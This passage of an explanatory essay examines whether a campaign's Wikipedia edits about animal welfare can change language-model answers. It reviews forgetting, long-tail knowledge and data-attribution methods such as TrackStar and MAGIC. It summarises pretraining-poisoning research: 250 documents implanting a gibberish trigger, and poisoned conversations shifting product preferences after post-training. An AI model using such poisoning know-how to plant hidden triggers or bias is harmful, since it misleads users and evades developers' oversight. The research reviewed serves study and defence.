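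Brazilek and colleagues ran their experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They argue that the campaign's effect would be only two to five times smaller in frontier models (the largest and most capable ones), even though those models train on much more text.

They start from the assumption that a document's influence falls in proportion to the total number of training tokens. Going from 1 trillion tokens, their figure for the small model's pretraining, to 15 trillion for a frontier model would then reduce it 15 times. But they say that every known pretraining mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, and that models may go through it several times. They therefore credit the frontier model with three times the normal weight and three passes:

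15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

They also cite reinforcement from news coverage and other texts, and say that larger models memorise more of their training text. They argue that models have already learned a lot about the supermarkets and restaurants in the edited articles, which the new information can connect to. They judged the range of two to five from all of these points, and the only calculation they give for it is the one above.

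Olmo 3's training mixture doesn't give Wikipedia extra weight, so the claim that every known mixture does is false. The formula also probably counts the same repetition twice. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight, which is why GPT-3's training made 3.4 passes over it, so multiplying the passes by the weight overstates the exposures. With three exposures instead of nine, the formula gives a 5-fold reduction, and with Olmo 3's 0.68 passes it gives a 22-fold reduction.

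The formula is also uneven, because it counts Wikipedia nine times for the frontier model and only once for the small model. If the small model's developer also repeated Wikipedia nine times, the reduction would be a factor of 15. But the small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, probably trained on far more than 1 trillion tokens, since Meta's model card gives a figure of up to 9 trillion. With 9 trillion tokens and equal treatment of Wikipedia, the reduction would again be a factor of about 1.7. The result may therefore be reasonable as a comparison of two pretraining runs, even though the inputs look wrong.

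Other texts that mention the egg promise make a frontier model more likely to know about it, but the formula doesn't subtract what the model would have learned without the edit.

### Why the formula compares the wrong runs

The much larger problem is that the effect measured in the 1-billion-parameter model came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The fine-tuning text was 236 passages, 118 from the campaign and the rest from unrelated Wikipedia articles. To apply the result to a frontier model, we have to compare the campaign's share of that text with its share of the frontier model's pretraining text.

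If the two kinds of passage are about equally long, the campaign made up half of the fine-tuning text. For the frontier model, we can keep the study's generous figure of nine exposures and assume that each passage has 200 tokens:

118 passages × 200 tokens × 9 exposures = 212,400 tokens

212,400 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.000000014

The campaign would supply about 1.4 of every 100 million training tokens. The share falls from one half to this figure, a reduction by a factor of about 35 million. That factor would be about 18 million if the passages were twice as long, and more than 100 million if there were three exposures instead of nine.

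The same gap appears in individual training steps. Training adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. In the fine-tuning experiment, each batch held four passages, so on average two came from the campaign. Soofi S processed about 25 million tokens per batch, and its first training phase had almost 800,000 batches. All 118 passages, repeated nine times each, would fill less than 1 per cent of one such batch.

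The effect isn't necessarily 35 million times smaller, because fine-tuning and pretraining differ in more than the amount of other text, including in how strongly each batch changes the model. But the study's estimate of two to five times doesn't account for the move from fine-tuning to pretraining, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

### Share and effect are not proportional

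A campaign's effect may not shrink in proportion to its share of the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) shows that a model may gain nothing from a source rich in facts until the source's mixture weight passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the model's capacity is better used on other data. The threshold depends on the model's size, and small models are especially likely to gain nothing from a low weight. This supports the view of Brazilek and colleagues that larger models can make more use of rare text, but a campaign could have no effect on a model that is too small or trained with too little weight on the source.

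The paper proposes training on a random subset of the source as one remedy. If the mixture weight stays the same, the model then sees each remaining fact more often. A campaign might likewise achieve more with ten facts that the model trains on many times than with a hundred that it trains on once, though the paper tested whole datasets, not groups of edits.

Irrelevant text can also reduce what a model learns by more than its share of the training data would suggest. *It's All Training* cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, rather than the factor of eight expected from the proportions alone.

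Measuring the campaign against all training tokens may understate its effect, because a page of computer code probably has little effect on what a model writes about a supermarket's eggs. Comparing the edit with other text on the same subject may be more useful. If the volunteer's paragraph accounts for nine of only 300 passages on the chain's egg policy in the training corpus, it makes up 3 per cent of the passages on that subject. If there are 30,000 such passages, it makes up 0.03 per cent.

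This comparison also casts doubt on the argument about familiar companies. A model may attach a new fact more easily to a famous supermarket, but it will also have trained on far more text about that supermarket, so an edit about a small regional chain might have more influence. Researchers could start to check this with Olmo 3, whose training text is public, by counting the passages about each company and comparing the counts with the model's answers.

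## What a model keeps from a passage it sees a few times

How much of a passage a model retains depends on more than the passage's share of the training text. When the egg paragraph comes up in training, the model gets slightly better at predicting it. Training then continues on much more text, which can undo the improvement. How much of the improvement remains depends mostly on how often the paragraph comes up and how much other text trains the model toward different answers.

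### What one exposure does

Suppose the paragraph lands in a batch with about 2,000 other stretches of text. One training step then works roughly like this:

1. For each text, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, including the loss on "2027" after "only cage-free eggs by" in the paragraph. Researchers call the result the gradient.
2. The algorithm averages the gradients of all the texts, so the paragraph supplies about one two-thousandth of the average.
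3. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. The learning rate, which developers usually reduce as training goes on, sets the size of the move.
4. Most training algorithms carry part of each move over into the following steps, so the paragraph's effect takes several steps to reach its peak.

After this, "2027" is a little more likely in that sentence. The next batches adjust the same parameters, even if they contain nothing about the chain's eggs. A page about a carmaker's promise to go electric "by 2030" may make "2027" less likely in similar sentences. Unrelated texts also change the parameters, and the gain gradually shrinks. Researchers call this forgetting. If the chain's promise comes up again before the gain has gone, the new gain adds to whatever is left of the old one.

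### A single exposure, measured directly

Researchers can measure the effect of one passage by comparing two training runs that differ only in that passage. That is far too expensive for a large model, but Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did it with very small ones. They trained 32 models in eight groups of four, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each model had 124 million parameters and used OpenAI's old GPT-2 design. The four models in a group started with the same random parameters and trained on the same text in the same order, so they were still identical after step 199.

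At step 200 of 9,536, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch for three of the four models in each group. Each replacement contained a different 194-token passage. One was about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964, one was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles session pianist, and one was random characters. The fourth model kept the original sequence.

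Fifty steps later, the models that had trained on the Nicol passage had a loss on it 0.044 nats lower than the models that had trained on the Harrington passage. (The nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) On the Harrington passage, the models that had trained on it had the lower loss, by 0.039 nats. Both differences appeared in all eight groups. Gains of this size would raise an average token probability of 10 per cent to about 10.4 per cent.

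At the end of training, Speck and Shepard detected no difference for either passage. For the Harrington passage, the smallest difference they had a good chance of detecting was 0.025 nats, so they would probably have noticed if the early gain had lasted in full. For the Nicol passage, it was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the early gain, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that gain faded. They could also have missed a small remnant of either gain. They added these measurements after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory.

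The exposure came only 2 per cent of the way through training, when the models had barely learned English, and more than 9,000 steps followed it. The gain from a passage seen near the end has much less time to fade, though the learning rate is lower by then and the initial gain may be smaller. The experiment also used only one size of model and one pair of readable passages. It is good evidence that a model can lose what it gained from a single early exposure, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

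Replacing the sequence did change the finished models' parameters. Their distance from the unchanged model's parameters was 44 per cent of the distance between those of two models with different random starts. But random characters moved the parameters about as far as the readable passages did, so the distance doesn't indicate what the sequence contained.

When Speck and Shepard compared the altered models with the unchanged one, the largest difference at the end was on a passage that the altered model had never trained on. Any change to the batch slightly changes later training, and the resulting drift can be mistaken for learning, so they compared models that had trained on different passages. A test of Wikipedia edits needs a similar control, in which the comparison model trains on other text in place of the edits.

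### Repetition, rewording and forgetting

A model may see an edit several times if the edit stays on a page for years. Chang, Park and colleagues studied the effect of repetition in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They used OLMo, an early relative of Olmo 3, because its developers had published copies of the model saved partway through pretraining.

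The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about invented subjects, such as a government on Mars, so that OLMo could not have learned the facts earlier. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining and inserted the passages into the ordinary text. Forty passages appeared once, another 40 appeared ten times in identical words, and the other 40 appeared ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between repetitions. The researchers tested what the model had learned by measuring the probability it gave to the correct ending of a sentence. Some test sentences came directly from the passages, some were rewordings, and some required combining several facts.

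Each exposure raised the probability of the right ending. Part of the gain faded before the next exposure, but the rest accumulated. Identical copies produced larger gains at first than reworded ones, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end both had led to similar improvements. With varied wording, the model also did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals. For a campaign, ten different accounts of the promise may therefore work better than ten copies of one account, because a shopper who asks about the supermarket's eggs won't use the article's exact words.

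The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than the one with 1 billion, as Brazilek and colleagues would expect. But a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one pretrained on 170 billion.

Chang and colleagues described forgetting with a simple formula. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the gain peaked, then:

share kept at t₂ ≈ share kept at t₁ − a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

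For the larger model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. If the logarithms are base 10, which fits the paper's other figures, a value of 0.25 means the model loses 25% of its peak gain between step 10 and step 100, and another 25% of the peak between step 100 and step 1,000. Forgetting is quick at first and then slows.

If forgetting continued in this way, the larger model would lose the whole gain after somewhere between 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens of further training. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, since Chang and colleagues followed the model for fewer than 7 billion tokens after the last exposure. They used the estimates to propose a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between exposures at which gains can still build up. If a fact appears at longer intervals, each gain disappears before the next one arrives, and longer training doesn't help.

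The previous section's generous figure for a frontier model was nine exposures in 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly, they would be about 1.7 trillion tokens apart, more than even the highest estimate of the threshold. On this reasoning, the model would forget the egg promise between exposures unless other texts also mentioned it. The last exposure might still leave a trace if it came late enough in training.

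This prediction is uncertain. The threshold depends heavily on batch size. When Chang and colleagues used batches one-sixteenth the size, the estimated thresholds were dozens of times lower. Some current models use larger batches than the 4 million tokens in the main experiment, so they may forget more slowly. The researchers also expect the threshold to vary with how many related facts the training text contains. They measured probabilities rather than answers, so they don't know how much a fact's probability must rise before the model states it.

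The two experiments fit together fairly well. Chang and colleagues' smaller batches held the same number of tokens as Speck and Shepard's. At that batch size, Chang and colleagues estimated that the model would completely forget an exact wording after about 3 to 9 billion tokens. Speck and Shepard's models trained on about 2.4 billion tokens after their single exposure. If they forgot at a similar rate, most of the gain would have disappeared by the end of training, and the rest would have been too small to detect.

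### How many documents it takes to change an answer

Older work on question answering gives a better idea of how much text a model needs before it states a fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested models on trivia questions and counted the documents relevant to each question in the models' training text. A document counted as relevant if it named both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

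People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do poorly on these questions just because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on the full corpus and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had few, because the model had seldom answered those correctly even when trained on the full corpus.

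BLOOM's results amount to a gain of about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. If we assume that accuracy rises evenly along that line, we can estimate what nine additional documents would do:

| Relevant documents before | Relevant documents after | Estimated gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 100 | 109 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.04 |
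| 10,000 | 10,009 | 0.004 |

These are rough averages from an old model. The count also includes many documents that don't help, since only a third of those in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question. A clear statement of the egg promise would probably do more than an average relevant document.

The pattern seems to hold in later models. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure entities than on well-known ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, concludes that models still often fail on rarely mentioned facts, even though larger models do better on average.

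In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed relevant documents in the training data and repeated part of the pretraining. Their results support a link between what a model knows and how often a subject and an answer occur together. But they also found that current methods of finding relevant documents can't fully explain what a model knows. Some of that knowledge presumably comes from texts the methods miss.

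Researchers who want to be sure a model learns a fact use much more repetition. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li showed small models each fact about invented people 1,000 times. The models learned the facts almost perfectly as long as the facts held no more than about 1.8 bits of information per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li chose to use 1,000 repetitions, so fewer might be enough. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work by the same pair showed that a model needs training on a fact in varied forms before it can reliably produce it when asked. A model can therefore complete the volunteer's sentence word for word and still fail to answer the shopper's question.

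### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

A security experiment seems to suggest that a small campaign could influence a model of any size. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase came before random gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 such documents to produce gibberish after the phrase, and they behaved normally without it. The attack failed when only 100 documents were used. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

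The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The animal welfare campaign would supply about half that much text at nine exposures per passage. If the number of documents matters more than their share of the training text, a few hundred good edits might seem to be enough.

But the trigger phrase was chosen to be rare. In the training data, gibberish almost always followed it, so no other documents trained the model to continue it differently. The shopper's question uses phrases that appear in many other texts, such as "animal welfare policy" and the supermarket's name, and each of those texts influences the model's answer. To change that answer, the volunteer's paragraph has to compete with all of them.

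The poisoned documents also all taught the same simple behaviour. The gibberish varied, but the model only had to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The campaign's passages concern many companies and public bodies, and a passage on one supermarket's eggs teaches a model little about another's. If each of 118 passages states a different fact and the model sees each passage nine times, it sees each fact only nine times, even though it has 1,062 exposures in total.

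The spacing between documents may also matter. In the run with the largest model, the poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens apart. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, close to the lowest estimate of when OLMo would completely forget a fact. A model may forget a trigger more slowly than a fact because so little other text involves it, but Souly and colleagues didn't test a run that long.

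They did find that later training can weaken a triggered behaviour. In another experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean text. The model gradually responded to the trigger less often, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data.

The model needed more poisoned documents in total to learn the behaviour when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate training steps matters, since several documents in one batch contribute to a single adjustment. If this also applies to facts, a model would learn less from ten copies of the egg paragraph in the same batch than from ten copies spread over different batches.

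### What post-training leaves in place

A model that learns a fact in pretraining may still lose it in post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their triggers would survive it. The best evidence comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues altered 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then post-trained the models.

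Three of the four kinds of change they tried were still measurable afterwards. The exception was a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Safety training directly teaches models to refuse such requests, and it seems to have largely removed the trigger's effect.

The change most relevant to a Wikipedia campaign used no trigger. Zhang and colleagues added conversations to the pretraining text in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After post-training, the altered models were more likely than unaltered ones to favour the chosen product or the false answer, including on questions that the researchers had kept out of the training text. Pretraining text can therefore influence answers to ordinary questions about brands, and post-training doesn't necessarily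 remove the effect.

However, the experiment used far more text than a real campaign would. One tenth of a per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or a million for each of the 100 comparisons if divided evenly, while an edit to a supermarket's article may add a few hundred. The text also consisted of conversations that answered the test questions directly, unlike an encyclopedia article. The researchers measured which of two statements the model gave a higher probability, not which one it would have written.

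The results suggest that post-training mostly changes what it directly addresses. Few post-training examples are likely to mention a particular supermarket's eggs, so a fact about them has a reasonable chance of surviving if the model learned it well. General opinions about farming are more likely to change, because developers often train assistants on how to handle contested subjects. These are inferences from a handful of experiments, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether triggered behaviours survive post-training as inconclusive.

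### What should be easiest to shift

A Wikipedia edit can probably change what a model says most easily by adding a single new fact about an obscure company. Little other text competes with it, and estimates from Kandpal and colleagues suggest that a few extra documents help most when few exist. But the model may still not learn the fact, because few other documents would repeat it before the model forgets it. BLOOM still got about three in four questions wrong when its training data contained 10 relevant documents.

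An edit about a well-known company can still influence a model if the fact it concerns is obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that when few documents named both the subject and the answer, the total number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy. A famous supermarket may appear in a million documents, but only a dozen of them may mention its egg policy. An edit about that policy could then have nearly as much influence as an edit about a small chain.

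The general associations of a well-known brand should be much harder to change. If someone asks for a description of the supermarket, the egg promise competes with everything the model has learned about the company's prices, history and stores. Zhang and colleagues showed that product preferences can change, but they used far more text than a campaign supplies. They tested smaller amounts only for the gibberish trigger, which still worked with a hundredth as much text.

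A model's stance on a contested subject, such as whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages, is likely to be the hardest thing to change, because the training text contains many arguments on every side and post-training may directly shape the answer. None of these experiments measured such a stance, though tests with state media text come closer.

Researchers have measured part of this ranking. Models answer questions about common facts more accurately than questions about rare ones, and enough text can shift their product preferences and factual comparisons. The rest is inference, because none of these studies showed a model an obscure fact, a brand association and an argument about a contested subject the same number of times and then compared how much its answers changed.

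## How data attribution estimates the influence of one document

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the volunteer's egg paragraph did to one particular model. The ideal comparison is with a second model trained on the same text without the paragraph. For a query, such as a question about the supermarket's animal welfare policy together with its right answer, the effect is:

effect = loss on the answer without the paragraph − loss on the answer with it

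A positive number means the paragraph made the right answer easier for the model to predict. Researchers call this number the leave-one-out effect, and data attribution methods try to estimate it without training the second model.

### Why retraining costs too much

Speck and Shepard did train the second model, but every passage they tested took another full training run. Testing every passage in C4 this way would take 365 million more runs. Even one run per passage might not be enough, because a single document's effect is small compared with the random variation between runs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured the effects of 50 passages on a small GPT-2 model with a training set of 1,024 passages. They repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), which took 2,550 runs in total.

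Leave-one-out can also miss real influence. If the corpus contains two copies of the egg paragraph, removing either one changes little, so both appear unimportant even if the model learned the promise from them. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles this by averaging a document's contribution over every possible subset of the other documents. The number of runs this needs doubles with each added document (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*). The 236 passages that Brazilek and colleagues used for fine-tuning would need about 10^71 runs.

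### Comparing gradients

For each parameter, a text's gradient gives the rate at which the loss on that text would rise if the parameter increased. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

Imagine a model with only two parameters. The gradient of the query's loss is (2, 1), so increasing the first parameter by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02, and increasing the second by 0.01 would raise it by about 0.01. The gradient for the egg paragraph is (3, 1). One training step on the paragraph at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the parameters by −0.03 and −0.01. The query's loss then changes by about:

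2 × (−0.03) + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.07

The paragraph lowers the loss on the query because training on either text would move the parameters in nearly the same direction. A shorter way to calculate the same number is to multiply the matching entries of the two gradients and add the results, which gives their dot product, 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, and then multiply that by minus the learning rate. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which depends only on their directions and ranges from −1 to 1. Here it is 7 ÷ (√5 × √10), or about 0.99.

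| Invented passage | Gradient | Dot product with the query | Change in query loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The egg paragraph | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| The opening of the first store | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A claim that the chain has made no promise | (−2, −1) | −5 | +0.05 | −1.00 |
| A very long page of recipes | (12, −9) | 15 | −0.15 | 0.45 |

The recipe page has the highest dot product because its gradient is large, but the egg paragraph has the highest cosine similarity. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, uses cosine similarity so that long answers don't dominate the ranking.

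### How TrackStar scores a document

TrackStar compares gradients in this way, after several corrections. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed it to score every passage in a large pretraining corpus. Earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had searched only a small part of the corpus, and for few queries. (Tyler Chang, the first author, is not the Chang who studied forgetting in OLMo.) The score is:

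score = ḡ(document) · ḡ(query)

ḡ = G ÷ length of G

G = R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient ÷ √V)

The calculation for each text runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, adding up the contributions of all the tokens in a training document, or of only the answer's tokens in a query.
2. Divide each entry by √V, the typical size of the gradient for that parameter. Otherwise a few parameters whose gradients are always large would decide the ranking.
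3. Use P, a fixed random projection, to compress the billions of entries to 65,536. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients and makes them small enough to store.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), which shrinks patterns that many gradients share.
5. Rescale the result to length 1, so that the final dot product is a cosine.

R replaces the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. An older method, influence functions, multiplies the document's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian before comparing it with the query's gradient. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, one extra document can't shift the trained model far that way, so the part of its gradient in that direction should count for less. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters would have 64 billion billion entries, so TrackStar approximates it from the compressed gradients.

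Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from training documents and partly from the queries:

R = λ × R(queries) + (1 − λ) × R(training documents)

The test on C4 used a λ of 0.99. If every query has the form "What is this company's animal welfare policy?", part of each gradient comes from that wording. A high λ reduces this shared part, so a document doesn't score well just because it contains similar questions.

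In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters trained on C4, TrackStar scored all 365 million passages in the dataset, about 160 billion tokens, for some 5,400 factual queries. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. For 51.5 per cent of the facts, at least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact. This fell to 39.3 per cent without R, the Hessian approximation, and to 1.5 per cent without either R or the rescaling of gradients to length 1, because long, irrelevant passages then often scored highest.

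### Stating a fact and influencing a prediction

BM25, an ordinary keyword search method, was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, and put one in its top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts. But the passages BM25 ranked in its top ten had less effect on the model. To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 per cent for TrackStar's top ten and 0.83 per cent for BM25's.

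In another test, TrackStar searched 19.6 million sentences from the introductions of Wikipedia articles. The sentences it ranked highest raised the probability by 0.90 per cent, compared with 0.52 per cent for sentences known to state the fact.

Some of the influential passages support an answer indirectly. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, the top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California, and the model may have guessed from the name. Other passages seem to be mistakes, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was about a comics podcast.

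A passage about another supermarket's egg policy could therefore influence an answer more than the volunteer's paragraph, even though only the volunteer's paragraph states the promise. But the most influential passages stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had been trained for longer.

Facts that appeared at least 10,000 times in C4 were an exception, with fewer of the top passages stating the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn such common facts early, so their gradients are small by the end of training. If so, a document with a low TrackStar score may still have taught the model something.

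A high score shows that learning from a document would push the model in a similar direction to learning the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on that document. The calculation needs only the finished model and the two texts, so a researcher could score a paragraph the volunteer wrote this morning against a model released two years ago. This matters for the study of PAW's edits, because Brazilek and colleagues applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text Meta hasn't published.

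### How MAGIC traces a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, estimate the leave-one-out effect more directly, by working backwards through a recorded training run. They give each training document i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and setting one weight to 0 removes that document. The loss on the query depends on all the weights, and for small changes a straight-line approximation works well:

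predicted loss ≈ original loss + Σ (∂loss/∂wᵢ) × (wᵢ − 1)

The derivative ∂loss/∂wᵢ measures how fast the query's loss would change if document i's weight, wᵢ, increased slightly. Removing the document takes wᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in loss is −∂loss/∂wᵢ. If the derivative is −0.004 for the egg paragraph and −0.003 for a newspaper story, removing the paragraph should raise the loss by 0.004, and removing both should raise it by 0.007.

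To compute the derivatives, the method needs the state of the model at every step, including the running averages that the optimiser keeps. If sₜ is the state before step t:

∂loss/∂w = Σ over all steps of (∂loss/∂sₜ₊₁) × (∂sₜ₊₁/∂w)

The second factor counts only the direct effect of the weights on step t. In practice, the calculation goes like this:

1. Train the model and save enough states to reconstruct the run.
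2. At the end, compute how the query's loss responds to each final parameter.
3. Go back one step and load its batch. Work out how each document in the batch affected the query's loss through that step.
4. Work out how the loss responds to the state before the step, and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each document's contributions.

The backward pass accounts for forgetting, which TrackStar can't do from a finished model alone. If later batches undo most of what the model learned from the egg paragraph, the backward pass reduces the paragraph's contribution accordingly.

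The method takes a lot of compute when there are many queries, because each query needs its own backward pass, and a pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out that one pass can measure a combination of queries. A researcher could score documents against the average loss on 80 questions with a single pass, but would lose the separate result for each question. They also propose ways to estimate the separate results with fewer than one pass per query, and tested them on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

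The straight-line approximation also requires that a small change in the weights have a small, steady effect on the trained model. Standard training doesn't always meet this condition. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which supplies the backward calculation, adapts training to meet it and uses models with up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a simpler fix, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and trace only the later ones. But the scores then leave out any effect of the documents used in those first steps.

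A MAGIC score is a causal estimate, but it applies only to the training run that the researcher traced. As Quirke and colleagues explain, Meta has released only the final parameters of its Llama models, so outsiders can use MAGIC on Llama only when they fine-tune it themselves. The score then applies to that fine-tuning run, not to Llama's pretraining.

### Checking the estimates by leaving documents out

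The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random group of documents, retrain the model, and record the loss on a query. They repeat this with many groups and calculate the rank correlation between the method's predicted losses and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put the groups in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the effects of groups are more stable than those of single documents.

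Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. When they removed a random 1 per cent, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods they tested did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed larger shares, such as 20 per cent, because the straight-line approximation gets worse further from the original training set.

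Quirke and colleagues compared MAGIC and TrackStar by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times with documents removed. MAGIC scored 0.983 and TrackStar scored 0.184. SOURCE, which approximates the training run from a few saved states, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC, an influence function method that doesn't compress gradients, scored 0.257. Quirke and colleagues' open-source software, Bergson, includes both MAGIC and TrackStar, and Brazilek and colleagues used it to study PAW's edits.

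Compression probably explains part of TrackStar's low score. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, TrackStar's score rose from 0.13 to 0.26 when they increased the storage for gradients from 36 to 575 gibibytes. The rescaling to length 1 may also lower the score, because it discards information about the size of each document's effect, which matters for predicting the loss after removing a group of documents.

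Li and colleagues also used their 2,550 runs to check predictions for single documents. Even after averaging over all 50 seeds, the rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF, their own method, and 0.36 for LoGRA, a close relative of TrackStar. A ranking from such a method is therefore weak evidence that one edit had more influence than another.

The top of a ranking can still be informative. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring passages for a query out of 232,585 and retrained the model. Perplexity on the query rose by about 0.9 for both methods, and fell by less than 0.1 when they removed the 128 lowest-scoring passages instead. They tested only ten queries. Quirke and colleagues ran a similar experiment using MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on text including biosecurity material. Leaving out the highest-scoring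 tenth of the tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

All these checks used small models or fine-tuning runs. The influence of a Wikipedia edit in a real pretraining corpus is harder to estimate, partly because other texts often repeat the same fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that attribution gets worse when a corpus contains redundant or distracting documents. News reports of the egg promise would be redundant, and similar promises by other supermarkets could be distracting.

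### The order of the training documents

MAGIC's accuracy depends on keeping the training order and starting parameters fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom divide prediction error into a part that a better method could remove and a part caused by randomness in training. When they remove documents and retrain with everything else unchanged, the random part disappears. A correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that MAGIC predicts changes to one training run very well.

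A campaign would rather know how its edits will affect the next model, whose training order nobody has chosen yet. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows how noisy the effect of one example can be when the training order isn't fixed. For a small network trained on data about concrete, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero when the order and starting parameters varied. The correlation rose when the researchers averaged the results over many training runs with different random seeds. Their network wasn't a language model, so the number of runs needed to estimate the effect of Wikipedia edits could be very different.

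Brazilek and colleagues ran MAGIC with five training orders and found that the ranks of individual edits changed from one order to another. Yet checks that retrained the model with groups of training data left out gave a perfect correlation every time. Both results can hold if the retrained models in each check kept the order of the original run, as Bergson allows, because such a check doesn't show how the scores would differ in another order.

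### From loss to written answers

TrackStar and MAGIC usually start from an answer that the researcher supplies. They estimate how a document affects how well the model predicts that answer, not what the model writes. If removing the egg paragraph raises the loss on one token from 2.300 to 2.304, the token's probability falls only from 10.03 to 9.99 per cent.

Bergson can also start from what a model writes. The researcher has the model answer a prompt several times and uses another model to score each answer for the behaviour of interest, such as mentioning the cage-free promise. Bergson then estimates which training documents made high-scoring answers more likely. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jaburi and others that used this approach to find the data behind harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model. Removing that data reduced the behaviour. To run the same check for the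 cage-free promise, a researcher would retrain the model without the passages with the highest estimated influence, ask the shopper's question again many times, and count how often the promise comes up.

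## The 2026 study of animal welfare edits

Brazilek and colleagues studied PAW's edits with TrackStar, MAGIC and a simpler fine-tuning comparison. In every experiment, the edits influenced a model's predictions of text about animal welfare more than its predictions of other text. The researchers conclude that the campaign influences how models handle animal welfare, "with no effect on unrelated queries about the same companies". Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, partly because of the texts they compared the edits with and partly because of the queries they used.

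### The campaign, the authors and the queries

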